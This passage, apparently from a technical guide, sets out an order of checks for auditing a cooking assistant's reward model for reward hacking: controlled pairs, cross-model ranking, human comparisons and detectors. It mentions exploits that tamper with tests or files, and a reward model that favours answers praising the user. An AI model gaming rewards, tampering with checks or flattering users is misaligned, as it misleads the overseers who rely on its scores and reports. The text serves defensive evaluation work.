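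Many of the exploits in RH-Detect involve tampering with tests or files, which has little to do with preference reward models. The closest category is gaming an evaluation through style, where the two best detectors were about 95% accurate. Sycophancy appears only in the multiple-choice questions, so the results in the table don't cover it.

### An order of checks for an unfamiliar reward model

Suppose a team has a reward model for a cooking assistant, 2,000 labelled pairs that weren't used to train the model, and a starting policy. The team runs the checks that take little work first, because their results help it design the ones that take more.

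1. **Check the labels and the accuracy.** The team finds out what the raters could see and how long they had, then measures accuracy. With 2,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points. If raters agree with one another 73% of the time, an accuracy of 70% is normal and 55% is a reason to stop.
2. **Read the top answers.** The policy writes 100 answers to each of 30 prompts, and a reader compares the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a middling one. Say 12 of the 30 top answers praise the user's question, but only 2 of the middling ones do.
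3. **Test each suspicion with controlled pairs.** The team adds praise to 200 ordinary answers, and 130 of the edited copies score higher than the originals. Chance alone would give about 100, and 130 is four standard deviations above that. The team then adds praise to wrong answers to see whether they overtake right ones, which shows whether the bias is large enough to matter.
4. **Compare with another reward model.** It should have a different base and, if possible, different labels. Because the two scales differ, the team ranks the 100 answers to each prompt under both models and reads those whose ranks differ most.
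5. **Optimise and ask people.** The team tries best-of-n sampling with increasing n, then trains a new policy on the frozen reward model. People compare answers from early and late in training without knowing which is which. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 points. If the learned reward has risen but people clearly prefer the earlier answers, training has gone too far.
6. **Run a detector on the new policy's answers.** Readers check what it flags, and any new pattern goes back to step 3.

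For an agent in a simulator, the team would also plot learned reward curves for recordings that include setbacks. They would use saliency maps and hand-made inputs to see what the network responds to. If a trusted reward function exists for part of the task, EPIC can measure how far the learned reward is from it.

If all six checks find no problems, the team knows that the reward model broadly agrees with its raters, that the tested features have little effect, and that people still like the answers after the amount of optimisation tried. These results apply to that policy and those prompts. The team would need to repeat at least steps 2, 5 and 6 for a stronger learning algorithm or a different kind of user. The checks would not detect a mistake shared by the raters, the reviewers and the second reward model.

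A random sample can also miss rare faults. If people read 3,000 random answers and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one answer in 1,000 has a fault they would recognise. But at a rate just under that limit, a set of 1,000 answers to one prompt has a 63% chance of containing at least one faulty answer, and best-of-1,000 sampling will choose it if the reward model scores it highest.
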